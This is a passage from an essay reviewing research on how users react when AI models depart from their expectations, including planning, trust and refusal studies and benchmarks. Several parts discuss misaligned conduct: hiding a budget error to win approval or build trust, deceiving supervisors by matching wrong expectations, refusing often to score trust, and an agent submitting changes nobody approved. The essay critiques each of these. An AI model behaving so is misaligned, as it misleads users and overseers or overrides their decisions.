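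Users protested in the opposite direction in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many asked for the old model back, and some described losing it as losing a friend. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. GPT-5 was meant to be less sycophantic, but the protest doesn't show that users were rejecting a more honest assistant, because their posts mix several complaints together. GPT-5 also wrote differently and had faults at launch, and OpenAI gave users no choice about switching.

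The next dispute is closer to the question of correct behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a different model for safety reasons, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. The replies may therefore have been correct under OpenAI's rules, but users complained that they were colder and that OpenAI had overridden their choice of model. A developer would need to know which complaint mattered more, because it could address the second by announcing the switch clearly, without changing the replies. It could test this by announcing the switch to only some users and comparing how many in each group continued the conversation.

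## Methods for predicting violations before they happen

OpenAI received the protests over GPT-4o only after it had changed the model. Developers would rather know beforehand which replies will surprise people and whether the surprise will do harm. Robotics researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade by estimating what a person expects a machine to do and measuring how far the machine's plan differs from that expectation. More recently, other researchers have asked language models to predict how users will react.

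### Planning around what people expect

Suppose someone asks a robot to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, point out that breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan for a robot that can't move around easily, but would alarm a person who doesn't know about that difficulty. Their method, explicable planning, looks for the plan with the lowest value of

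cost(plan) + α × dist(plan, expected plan).

A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and its cost is the resources those actions use. The expected plan is the one the person thinks the robot will follow, given what the person believes the robot can do. The function dist measures how much the robot's plan differs from the expected one. The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to avoid surprising the person, and if α is zero, the robot ignores the person's expectations.

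A person's idea of the robot can't be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues have people watch plans and label each action with the task it seems to serve. If a rover drives towards a box, an observer might label the action "collect", but give no label if the rover then drives back for no visible reason. The share of actions with a label is the plan's explicability score. The researchers then train a conditional random field, a statistical model that predicts a sequence of labels from a sequence of observations, to label new plans in the same way.

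Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the light ones, so the plan that took the robot the least effort could seem roundabout. The 13 participants found a purpose for 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% in the explicable ones. In a separate simulation, explicable plans took about 6.5% more steps on average. The learned scores generally fell between 50% and 150% of the true ones, so they may be good enough for choosing between two plans, but they're a poor estimate of how surprising either one is.

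In some settings the designer already knows what people expect, because there are rules or customs. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, asked 20 licensed drivers how a self-driving car should behave and wrote the majority's answers into a model of the human's expectations. They then measured the distance between the car's plans and the expected ones in three ways. The simplest is

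action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan).

The second distance does the same for links in which one action makes the next possible. The third compares the situations that the two plans produce, step by step. The drivers also marked each action in 40 plans as expected or not, and a regression was fitted to predict these scores from the three distances. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. Kulkarni and colleagues don't say whether they calculated these figures on plans held back from training, so the fit may be worse on new plans. But people gave the explicable plans higher scores in all 13 new driving problems.

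Kulkarni and colleagues excluded questions from their model when drivers disagreed on the answer, even though these questions are very important for predicting violations. All 20 drivers thought the car should signal before changing lanes, but they split 11 to 9 on whether it should signal when it drifts from the centre of its lane. Whatever the car does when it drifts will therefore surprise about half of its passengers.

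The same distance measure applies to the charity worker's budget. The worker expects two actions, polishing the text and returning it. An assistant that also adds up the figures and reports the error performs four, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The distance is the same if the assistant silently changes the total instead of reporting the error. OpenAI's rules allow the first reply and forbid the second, so correctness has to be judged separately from this distance, which measures only surprise.

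### Changing the expectation instead

A machine can also keep its plan and correct the person's idea of it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes a "minimally complete explanation", the least information that would make the person see the machine's plan as the best one. The machine adds the cost of communicating the explanation to the cost of the plan, and compares the total with the cost of doing what the person expected.

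Kulkarni and colleagues note that explanations take effort to absorb, especially when someone is busy with something critical, and that sometimes communication is impossible. Acting as expected avoids both problems. But the plan the person expects may be very inefficient or impossible for the machine, and following it leaves any mistaken belief uncorrected. They also mention, as a topic for future work, machines that deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations.

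In the budget case, the worker wrongly believes that the total is right. The smallest useful explanation is therefore one sentence saying that the four lines add up to $51,550, and that sentence already makes up most of the note. Polishing without mentioning the error would match the worker's expectations by leaving the false belief uncorrected.

### Choosing by current trust

Zahedi and colleagues make the robot's choice of plan depend on how much its supervisor already trusts it. In their model, the supervisor either watches the robot or leaves it alone, and watches less as trust grows. If the robot follows the plan the supervisor expects, trust rises by one level. If it follows its own most efficient plan, it may lose trust when watched, but it gains trust if it reaches its goal unwatched.

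In one demonstration, the four trust levels have values of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76, and the chance that the supervisor watches the robot is one minus that value. A surprising plan at the second level therefore has a 0.74 chance of lowering trust and otherwise raises it. At the top level, the chance of lowering trust is only 0.24. The best policy is to do what the supervisor expects at the three lower levels and choose the lowest-cost plan at the top. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had a long-run cost of 179, compared with 416 for a robot that always did what the supervisor expected.

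Zahedi and colleagues then recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch it or earn extra points by labelling images. By the last round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took its most efficient plan. Trust grew fastest when the robot always did what people expected, but that robot was much less efficient overall. The size of this difference in efficiency is uncertain, partly because it depends on the large penalties that the researchers assigned to clearing or crossing rubble.

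The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. The published statistics suggest that this left at most 60 people. People who stop watching may be the ones who trust the robot most, so excluding them could have distorted the averages.

Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot is right about its task, though they acknowledge that a robot with a faulty model shouldn't build complete trust, because nobody would be watching when it failed. A more basic problem for assistants is that both of the robot's plans reach the goal and differ only in efficiency and in how odd they look, whereas silent polishing doesn't give the charity worker an acceptable application. An assistant that followed the trust-aware policy literally would polish silently for the first few weeks to build trust and only then report errors, by which time the worker might have lost the grant.

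### Expected behaviour and expected outcomes

Sometimes the behaviour a person expects won't produce the outcome they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of a user who asks a robot for tea. The user tells it to fetch a ladder and take the good tea leaves from the cupboard, but the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still infer from these instructions that the user may care about the quality of the leaves, ask to confirm this, and find another way to get them. It then meets the user's expectation about the tea, even though it may behave nothing like the user imagined.

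In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) apply the idea to reward functions, which score how good each situation is. They represent a person's expectations as a list of situations the machine should reach or avoid. A reward function that seems right to the person is misspecified if, given how the world really works, at least one of the best policies under it violates an expectation on the list.

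They also prove that sometimes no reward function can solve the problem. For example, suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has them the wrong way round. No reward can both make the machine press the safe switch and look right to the supervisor, who believes that switch leads to the unsafe state. The supervisor expects to end up safe whichever switch leads there, so they argue that the machine should try to recover this expectation from the reward.

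Their algorithm first identifies the situations that every best policy would reach if the supervisor's beliefs were true, and those that none would reach. The supervisor may want the first group and may want to avoid the second. The algorithm then looks for a plan that reaches all of the first group and none of the second in the real world, and asks questions only if it can't find such a plan. In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, which asks no questions, violated between about one and six expectations. But in these tests a program answered every question correctly, and the algorithm was given the simulated supervisor's beliefs from the start.

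This distinction applies to the budget example. A worker who writes "Polish only the wording" believes the total is right. The worker predicts that the assistant won't comment on the figures and wants an application that meets the limit. Because the total is wrong, the assistant can't satisfy both. By adding a note about the total, it violates the expectation about behaviour to help meet the one about the outcome. A prediction based only on the expectation about behaviour will overestimate how badly the worker takes the news.

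### A benchmark for refusals

The robots in these studies never refuse a command. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No: The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark*, built a simulation in which they can. A simulated person gives commands, some of them risky, and the robot has seven possible actions. It can comply, refuse without a reason, refuse with a neutral explanation, refuse with an expression of concern, refuse and offer a safer option, ask for clarification, or propose an alternative without refusing. The simulated person's trust then changes according to a formula:

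new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + a × safe − b × violation + c × explanation.

The last three terms are 1 if the step ended safely, ended in harm or included an explained refusal, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The constant λ is the share of trust that fades at each step.

To estimate the weights a, b and c, Kuzmenko and Shvai ran a vignette study with 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. They read ten scenarios, such as a supervisor asking a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot complied, refused with concern, or refused and offered a safer option. Average trust was 2.84 out of 7 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered a safer option.

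The researchers then trained four policies by trial and error in the simulation. They tested the policies on simulated people like those used in training, and on others with different temperaments under less predictable conditions.

| Policy | Risky commands that ended in harm | Refusals per episode | Simulated trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Refuse above a fixed level of risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 0.26 |
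| Trained policies, familiar people | 1.3% to 1.9% | 14.2 to 16.9 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Trained policies, unfamiliar people | 8.3% to 11.4% | 25.5 to 31.2 | 0.46 to 0.58 |

One trained policy could not choose to comply when the estimated risk was high. Harm still followed 1.3% of risky commands with familiar people and 8.3% with unfamiliar ones, although according to the abstract this restriction eliminated unsafe compliance. Asking questions and proposing alternatives seemed to matter most. When the researchers removed both actions from a policy, the rate of harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the policy became much worse at distinguishing justified refusals from unjustified ones.

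These results are weak evidence about people, because the formula generates the trust values in the table. It raises trust after every explained refusal, however many came before and whether or not the command was dangerous, and it subtracts nothing for needless refusals. A policy can therefore score high on trust by refusing often and explaining each time, whereas users in the experiments on refusals were dissatisfied even when they got a reason.

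The ratings also cover only part of what the simulation needs. Every scenario was clearly risky, so participants never rated a needless refusal. As Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge, they also didn't rate a clarifying question or a standalone alternative, although these actions had the largest effect. Participants never saw a refusal without a reason, and single ratings can't measure how quickly trust fades.

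Another problem is that the benchmark decides whether a refusal is justified by comparing the risk with a threshold that depends on the simulated person's trust and mood. Refusing the same dangerous command can therefore count as right with one person and wrong with another. This confuses whether the robot should refuse with whether the person will accept the refusal, and a useful predictor has to keep the two separate.

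### Language models as predictors

Language models can respond to any wording, so they might predict reactions that a formula with a few weights can't. The largest test so far is Hong, Zeng and colleagues' *UXBench* (2026), which uses conversations from a Chinese AI assistant. *UXBench* tested whether 26 models could tell which of 2,000 replies had received positive feedback from users and which had received negative. The replies were split evenly between the two, so guessing would score 50%.

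| Judge | All replies | Replies users liked | Replies users disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Model trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 models were better at recognising replies that users liked than ones they disliked, although a warning system needs to catch the disliked ones. Training a model on about 17,000 examples of real feedback helped with the disliked replies. Asking a model to infer what the user was like before judging the reply also helped with them, and raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average across five models. Asking models to reason step by step or showing them examples did not help consistently.

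The trained model's accuracy would look much worse in ordinary use, where most replies don't annoy anyone. If users would dislike 500 of 10,000 replies, the model would catch 362 of them but also raise about 1,700 false alarms among the other 9,500. Fewer than one alarm in five would be correct, so an assistant that softened or dropped every flagged reply would mostly be changing replies that users wouldn't have disliked.

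The test also measures approval, which differs from surprise and cooperation. The most common fault in the disliked replies was excessive length. The researchers removed conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content, and probably many justified refusals with them. A model could therefore do well on this test without being able to predict how users react to a correct refusal.

Two other studies found mixed results on how well models match human judgements. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had people and Claude Sonnet 4 rate flattery and agreement in 160 conversations. The model's ratings matched one person's at least as closely as another person's did. But recognising flattery is easier than knowing whether a particular user will welcome it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall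 quality correlated well with people's for human-written replies (0.63) but not at all for replies written by a language model. When Gemini was given examples of human ratings, the second correlation rose as high as 0.66. Developers should therefore test a predictor against people's reactions to the kind of reply it will judge.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, built prediction into the assistant itself. Their assistant writes a draft, predicts the user's response, and revises the draft if the predicted response sounds dissatisfied. The user sees only the last version. During training, the assistant learns from the responses that the drafts actually receive. The researchers measured how many words the predicted and actual responses shared, on a scale from 0 to 100:

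| Task | Trained to predict responses | Same method without that training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7 | 14.0 |
| Programming | 43.8 | 12.8 |
| Writing | 35.8 | 15.8 |

Training the assistant to predict responses also improved its work, and it needed fewer messages from the user (8% fewer in programming and 17% fewer in writing). But the user was always another language model, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step. A simulated user is probably more predictable than a person, and it can't get annoyed and stop using the assistant for good.

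The method could also remove correct content from a reply. If the assistant predicted that the charity worker would answer "I only asked about the wording", it would revise the draft, and the simplest revision is to delete the note. In the researchers' tasks, the reward for a good final result discourages this. Where nobody can score the result, the assistant might have only the predicted complaint to guide its revision.

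### A worked score for the budget note

A developer could combine a prediction of this sort with a judgement of quality, in a formula much like that of explicable planning:

score = quality − w × (chance of violation × loss of cooperation).

Quality is how well the reply meets a stated standard. The chance of violation is the probability that this user finds the reply unexpected and dislikes it. The loss of cooperation is how much less the user would then do with the assistant's help, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the user stops using the assistant). The weight w sets how much cooperation matters compared with quality.

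The assistant might correct the total bluntly, polish the text silently, or say at the start that it will point out any figures that don't add up. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Reply | Quality | Chance of violation | Loss of cooperation | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correction with advance notice | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
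| Silent polishing | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The correction with advance notice ranks first at w = 1, and can still do so despite a fairly large error in the estimates. If the true chance of violation for the blunt correction were 0.3, half the estimate, its score would rise to 0.85, just below the 0.86 for the correction with notice. If the chance for the correction with notice were also 0.45, 50% above the estimate, its score would fall to about 0.82 and the blunt correction would rank first. Errors of this size are plausible, given how rough the learned scores were in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

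The choice of w matters more. Below about 0.24, the blunt correction wins. Silent polishing overtakes the correction with notice when

0.60 − 0.01w > 0.95 − 0.09w, or w > 4.375.

A developer that cares enough about keeping users happy would therefore leave the error in the application. It could prevent this by excluding incorrect replies before calculating any scores. Under OpenAI's revised rules, which tell the model to point out information the user has overlooked, silent polishing would drop out and no value of w could bring it back. If the request came through software that pastes the reply straight into the application, the earlier rule on transforming text would exclude both visible corrections instead. (Whether a developer should train a model on such a score is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

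The formula also makes silent polishing look better for cooperation than it is. Silent polishing has a small expected loss because it gives the worker nothing to accept or reject, but the worker also can't fix an error that nobody has mentioned.

### What a predictor needs to know

The invented chances and losses would have to come from data. Six inputs seem necessary, and the evidence for them is uneven.

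| Input | Example | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Copy-editor or financial adviser | Good for expectations: people expected more individual attention from a salesperson than from a chatbot |
| Stakes | A lost grant or an awkward sentence | Mixed: a rebuke seemed too harsh for a minor request, but seriousness didn't change which refusals people preferred |
| Prior notice | "I'll point out figures that don't add up" | Promising: lowering expectations removed the harm from a humanlike chatbot, but nobody tested a correct refusal or correction |
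| History | Weeks of polished text without comment | Moderate: the same delay had opposite effects on new and experienced chatbot users |
| Ambiguity of the act | A note that could be help or interference | Almost none: the experiments didn't measure it beforehand |
| Standing of the assistant | Its past accuracy and how much the user likes it | Mixed: expert labels raised expectations, while warmth made people more willing to cooperate |

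Prior notice is the easiest of these for a developer to change. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) recommends that designers make a table matching people's expectations to each part of a robot, then warn users about any expectation the robot has to break and explain why. Leahy and Siu cite earlier research to support the value of such warnings, but they haven't tested their own procedure.

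Some evidence also supports using two inputs that aren't in the table. One is the user's mood, as the experiments with angry customers suggested. The other is a profile of the user, which helped the language models in *UXBench*, although it's unclear which details of the profile helped.

A predictor that only added up these inputs would not capture the main claim of Burgoon's theory, that an assistant's standing matters most when its behaviour is ambiguous. The model would need a term that multiplies standing by ambiguity, with ambiguity measured beforehand among people who don't know who the sender is.

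## How far the findings transfer to present assistants

A developer could take the inputs for such a predictor from existing experiments only by assuming that the results hold for its own assistant. Burgoon's first participants reacted to other people. Most later researchers collected ratings instead of recording behaviour, studied a single short encounter, and recruited in a few countries. Most of the machines they tested only talked.

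### From people to machines

Researchers often justify applying theories about people to computers with the claim that computers are social actors (CASA). In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people automatically apply human social rules to machines that show enough social cues, even though they know the machines aren't human. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews evidence for this, such as findings that people rated a computer more favourably when it was on their team and preferred computers that flattered them. Lew and Walther's finding that attentive replies helped a chatbot and a human about equally also fits this claim.

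People tend to judge an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the rating than when someone else does. In one of the founding experiments, from 1994, Nass and colleagues tested whether people show computers the same politeness. Students evaluated a computer tutor either on the computer that had taught them or on an identical one in another room. An index of their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7. The original had about ten people per group, and its statistics imply a difference of roughly 1.6 standard deviations. The replication rules out an effect near that size, but not a small one.

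Heyselaar suggests that people were polite in 1994 because a computer with any social behaviour was new to them, and predicts that social responses to chatbots will fade too. But without a separate measure of novelty, this explanation could fit almost any result. For example, Heyselaar treats a car's voice navigation as novel in 2005 but a text chatbot as familiar in 2003. Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The tutor called itself "this computer" and never "I", whereas present assistants write in the first person. The replication is therefore evidence against the claim that people are polite to *all* computers, but weaker evidence about assistants.

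Gambino and colleagues propose that people still follow scripts without thinking, but that experience has given them separate scripts for machines. A user might respond to an assistant's refusal by immediately rephrasing the request, as one student in the ChatGPT logs did, but ask a colleague who refused to explain why. Burgoon's theory can accommodate this because it requires only that people have expectations, not that they expect the same of machines as of people. But researchers can't infer what people expect of machines from studies of human conversation.

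*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combines 146 studies that compared a machine with a human partner who performed equally well. It provides the best evidence on how responses to the two differ.

| Response to the machine, compared with the human | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
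| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trust shown in behaviour, such as relying on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Social alignment, which includes taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

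In these results, people rely on a machine about as much as on a person, but they are less willing to give something up for it. The charity worker who corrects the total after reading the assistant's note is taking advice, so the machine penalty found in games may have little bearing on that decision. The penalty matters more when cooperating means doing the assistant a favour, such as giving it a rating or donating towards its development.

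The lower scores for competence and likeability suggest that a machine may start with a lower reward valence than a person who does equally good work. If so, users may more often see its unrequested corrections as interference.

### From ratings to behaviour

The experiments on refusals and disagreement mostly recorded what people said about a reply. Two large meta-analyses compare such attitudes with behaviour, but both cover whether people prefer machines or humans, not how they react to surprise.

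Xin Qin and colleagues analysed 163 studies with 82,078 participants in *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025). People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. Users may therefore accept correction more readily when an assistant checks a sum in their budget than when it advises them about a quarrel with a friend. Appreciation of AI was weaker when researchers measured behaviour instead of attitudes, so people who say they welcome an accurate machine may use it less than we would expect from their answers.

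Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, seem to find the opposite in 327 studies of customers. Customers rated machines worse than human staff on perceptions, attitudes and intentions (correlations of −0.07 to −0.38). For behaviour, such as choosing or buying, the correlations were −0.01 to −0.04, and none differed reliably from zero.

The two findings are compatible if people's ratings exaggerate both enthusiasm and dislike compared with how they act. Qin and colleagues' result could also mean that people's behaviour is generally less favourable to AI than their ratings, in which case the findings would conflict. Either way, a developer can't use a one-point drop in satisfaction to predict how many users will leave.

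The evidence on chatbots is thinner than these totals suggest, because only eight of the 261 chatbot results that Gelbrich and colleagues collected measured behaviour. That is too few to rule out a real difference. An average near zero can also hide large effects in particular cases, such as the sales calls in which early disclosure cut purchases by about 80%.

Another of their results bears more directly on refusals. Machines were at less of a disadvantage when the outcome was bad for the customer. This suggests that although users may dislike any refusal, they don't hold it against a machine more than they would against a person.

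Studies of imagined encounters can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues found that participants who only read about an interaction rated machines 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans on qualities such as empathy and rapport. In live interactions, participants rated machines 0.08 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. This is a reason to discount vignette studies, including the small-talk experiments and many of those on robots that refuse. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) similarly argue, from 440 results, that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

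People can also be wrong about their own habits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they checked everything a language model wrote, yet accepted its summaries uncritically. Recording whether users check a correction is therefore much more reliable than asking them whether they would.

### From one encounter to months of use

Reactions caused by surprise should fade as users learn what to expect, and early enthusiasm can fade too. Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost most of that advantage within three weeks. In another three-week study, people's ratings of a chatbot's likeability and believability fell with each conversation.

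In *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards (2022) gave American college students a furry robot kitten to keep at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and interviewed nine of them after six weeks. The kitten purred, meowed and moved its paws when stroked, and could do nothing else. Several students were disappointed because they had imagined something like the walking robots they had seen in videos. Others had expected hard white plastic and were delighted by the fur. Whether the robot violated expectations for better or worse therefore depended on what each student had pictured.

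Students played with the toy kitten often at first and then less. One said that it "just kind of blended into the rest of my life". Another kept hoping for weeks that it would learn new actions, so a wrong expectation can persist despite a good deal of contrary evidence. But the students described their first expectations only at the end, when they already knew how things had turned out. The kitten also purred on contact and couldn't refuse or correct anyone, so the study doesn't show how people react when an assistant does.

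With language models, by contrast, users' opinions have improved with use, at least over short periods. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a model about relationships once a day for five days. People's ratings of its competence, its usefulness and their closeness to it rose with repeated use, which affected the ratings more than whether the model had personal information about the user. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), trust rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with each turn of a single writing session, mainly among people who had started with little trust. A user with a low opinion of an assistant may therefore come to think better of it if they keep using it.

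Five days may be too short for the novelty to wear off. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research recommending studies of at least four weeks, because opinions may rise and then fall. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues was the longest of those in which an assistant disagreed with people. It lasted only three weeks, but users showed no sign of getting used to disagreement.

Records of ordinary use suggest that individual users adapt only slightly to an assistant. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individuals' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because newer users differed from earlier ones. A developer who saw complaints about refusals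 decline over a year could therefore conclude that users had adapted, even if the decline came from a change in who was using the assistant.

Hicke and Tomlinson measured habits, not expectations, and someone can learn to expect a refusal without changing how they write. But people need repetition to adapt, so if an assistant finds an error in one budget out of 50, its note will probably be nearly as unexpected in the second year as in the first month.

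### From the people studied to other users

If the content of expectations varies between cultures, as Burgoon thought, one country's results may not predict another's. In the studies that Gelbrich and colleagues combined, 48% of participants whose location was reported lived in North America, 34% in Asia and 16% in Europe, leaving about 2% for Africa, Latin America and everywhere else.

In the clearest comparison, Karpus and colleagues found a machine penalty among Americans but not among Japanese participants. Qin and colleagues found wider differences between countries. Appreciation of AI was stronger where unemployment was low, and aversion was stronger where more people had degrees and used the internet. These are correlations between countries, so they don't show that education makes any individual more averse to AI, but they make it risky to assume that people everywhere will come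 to accept AI as they gain access to it.

Politeness norms are likely to cause trouble for refusals and corrections. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, these norms differ between cultures, but models trained mostly on English text tend to default to the directness of English speakers. A correction that seems suitably brisk to a user in Chicago could seem rude to one in Osaka, even if both would want to know about the error. None of the studies discussed here tests this by giving users in different countries the same refusal or correction and measuring what they had expected.

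### From chat to agents

Many assistants now carry out tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, but most of the evidence concerns single replies from weaker systems. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* lists no study later than 2022, and Gelbrich and colleagues stopped searching in June 2023. Gelbrich and colleagues found that chatbots' disadvantage was smaller in newer publications, so even the direction of some older results may no longer hold. For example, the machine penalty was absent when British students could talk with GPT-5.2 in 2026.

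An unexpected action can do far more harm than an unexpected reply in a chat. Suppose the charity worker asks an agent to finish the application overnight and submit it before a 9 a.m. deadline, and the agent finds that the budget is $1,550 over the limit. In a chat, the worker would spend a few seconds reading about the problem. If the agent stops to ask, it respects the worker's right to decide, but the worker may wake up to a missed deadline. If it cuts the travel budget and submits, it may commit the charity to a plan nobody approved.

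Long tasks also give an agent more chances to surprise its user. If each step has a probability q of departing from what the user expects, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one surprise in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 2%, one reply in 50 surprises the user, and a task of 100 steps has an 87% chance of containing at least one surprise. The user may also discover several surprises together, hours later, when it is harder to see why the agent acted as it did.

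None of the studies discussed here measures how people respond when a capable agent does something correct but unexpected during a long task. The closest, the firefighting game and the trust-aware planning experiment, used simple simulated robots, and participants had nothing of their own at stake. *From Tools to Agents* combines 287 results on people's acceptance of AI as a tool and as an agent, but accepting an agent in general is different from tolerating a particular surprise. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes a trial of an agent that contacted people unprompted to help them plan their day. The trial had 12 participants and was too short to show whether they gained or lost trust.

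### Which results survive

In this table, "untested" means that none of the studies discussed here tests the step.

| Step | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| From people to machines | Mixed | People rely on machines about as much as on humans, but sacrifice less for them |
| From ratings to behaviour | Mixed | Preferences in ratings often shrink in behaviour, and few chatbot studies measured behaviour |
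| From one encounter to months | Mixed | Ratings of some older machines fell with use, while those of a language model rose over five days |
| From the people studied to others | Mixed for cooperation, untested for reactions to refusals and corrections | The machine penalty appeared in the United States but not in Japan |
| From chat to long-running agents | Untested | The nearest experiments used simple simulated robots |

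No result has passed all five steps, because no one has tested the last. The result that passes the most steps is that people can rate an assistant lower for disagreeing with them and still keep working with it. Researchers have found this with language models, in behaviour as well as ratings, and over three weeks. But they paid participants to stay, which an ordinary developer doesn't do.

Explained refusals do better than bare ones with both chatbots and robots, but almost all the evidence comes from ratings rather than behaviour. The machine penalty is well established in behaviour, with real money at stake, but it depends on the country and perhaps on whether the players can talk to each other.

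## Whether alignment targets should include users' expectations

A developer has to choose an alignment target, the standard it uses to train and test an assistant, before researchers have settled how users react to correct behaviour. It could treat users' expectations in four ways. It could leave expectations out and train only on accuracy and its own rules. It could make meeting them one of the assistant's goals. It could first decide what is correct for the assistant to say or do, then use expectations only to choose how the assistant says or does it. Or it could try to change expectations by telling users in advance what the assistant will do and explaining its conduct afterwards.

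Developers can combine these approaches, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The approaches lead to different behaviour mainly when a user expects the assistant to do something it shouldn't.

### Leaving expectations out

A fixed standard is the same for everyone, and outsiders can check whether an assistant meets it. If two people paste in the same faulty budget, the assistant should tell both about the extra $1,550, and a tester can check whether it did without knowing anything about either person. If the target depended on what each user expects, a tester who found no note about the error couldn't tell whether the assistant had failed or had deferred to a user who dislikes such notes.

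Fixed rules can also make an assistant less surprising. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI says it includes default instructions, even though a model could in theory derive many of them from broader principles, because deriving them on the fly would be impractical and would make the model's behaviour less predictable.

But no developer can leave expectations out completely, because they are part of what a request means. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Deleting them fits the literal words, and only the user's expectation of a tidier desktop rules it out. A developer can still leave out the user's likely reaction. An assistant may need to know what someone expects in order to understand the request, but the developer doesn't have to reward it for pleasing them.

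Expectations can also inform the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new edition of its rulebook. The answers should show what people think an assistant ought to do, which is more useful for writing rules than what one user wants to hear today. However, the people who respond probably aren't typical users.

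### Making expectations a goal

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant's function as partly to act in line with the user's expectations. By this definition, an assistant that sends an email in a way its user didn't expect is malfunctioning, though it is still an assistant.

The best argument for this position is that people who delegate a task can't watch every step, so they need to be able to predict roughly what will happen. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, an assistant booking a restaurant asks about cuisine, location and time, looks at the user's calendar, and checks in about the options before it books. Each question prevents a surprise while that is still easy to do.

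Taken literally, the definition would make the budget note a malfunction, since the charity worker expected only polished text. But the worker also expected the application to meet the limit, and polishing the text without adding the note would leave that expectation unmet. The definition doesn't specify which expectation should take priority. It also isn't meant to determine what is right, because Gabriel and colleagues deliberately exclude moral criteria from it. Their account gives an assistant a good reason to check before doing something surprising, but a much weaker reason to treat the user's expectation as the standard of correct behaviour.

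Some expectations are unjust. Suppose a landlord has an assistant draft replies to prospective tenants, and expects it to turn down everyone with a foreign name. If the assistant has done this before, the landlord's prediction may be accurate, but that doesn't entitle the landlord to another such letter. Bicchieri points out that people come to think that what is usually done ought to be done, so each letter would strengthen the landlord's sense of entitlement to the next. Ratings wouldn't filter out such cases, because people in the refusal experiments preferred full compliance whatever the motive.

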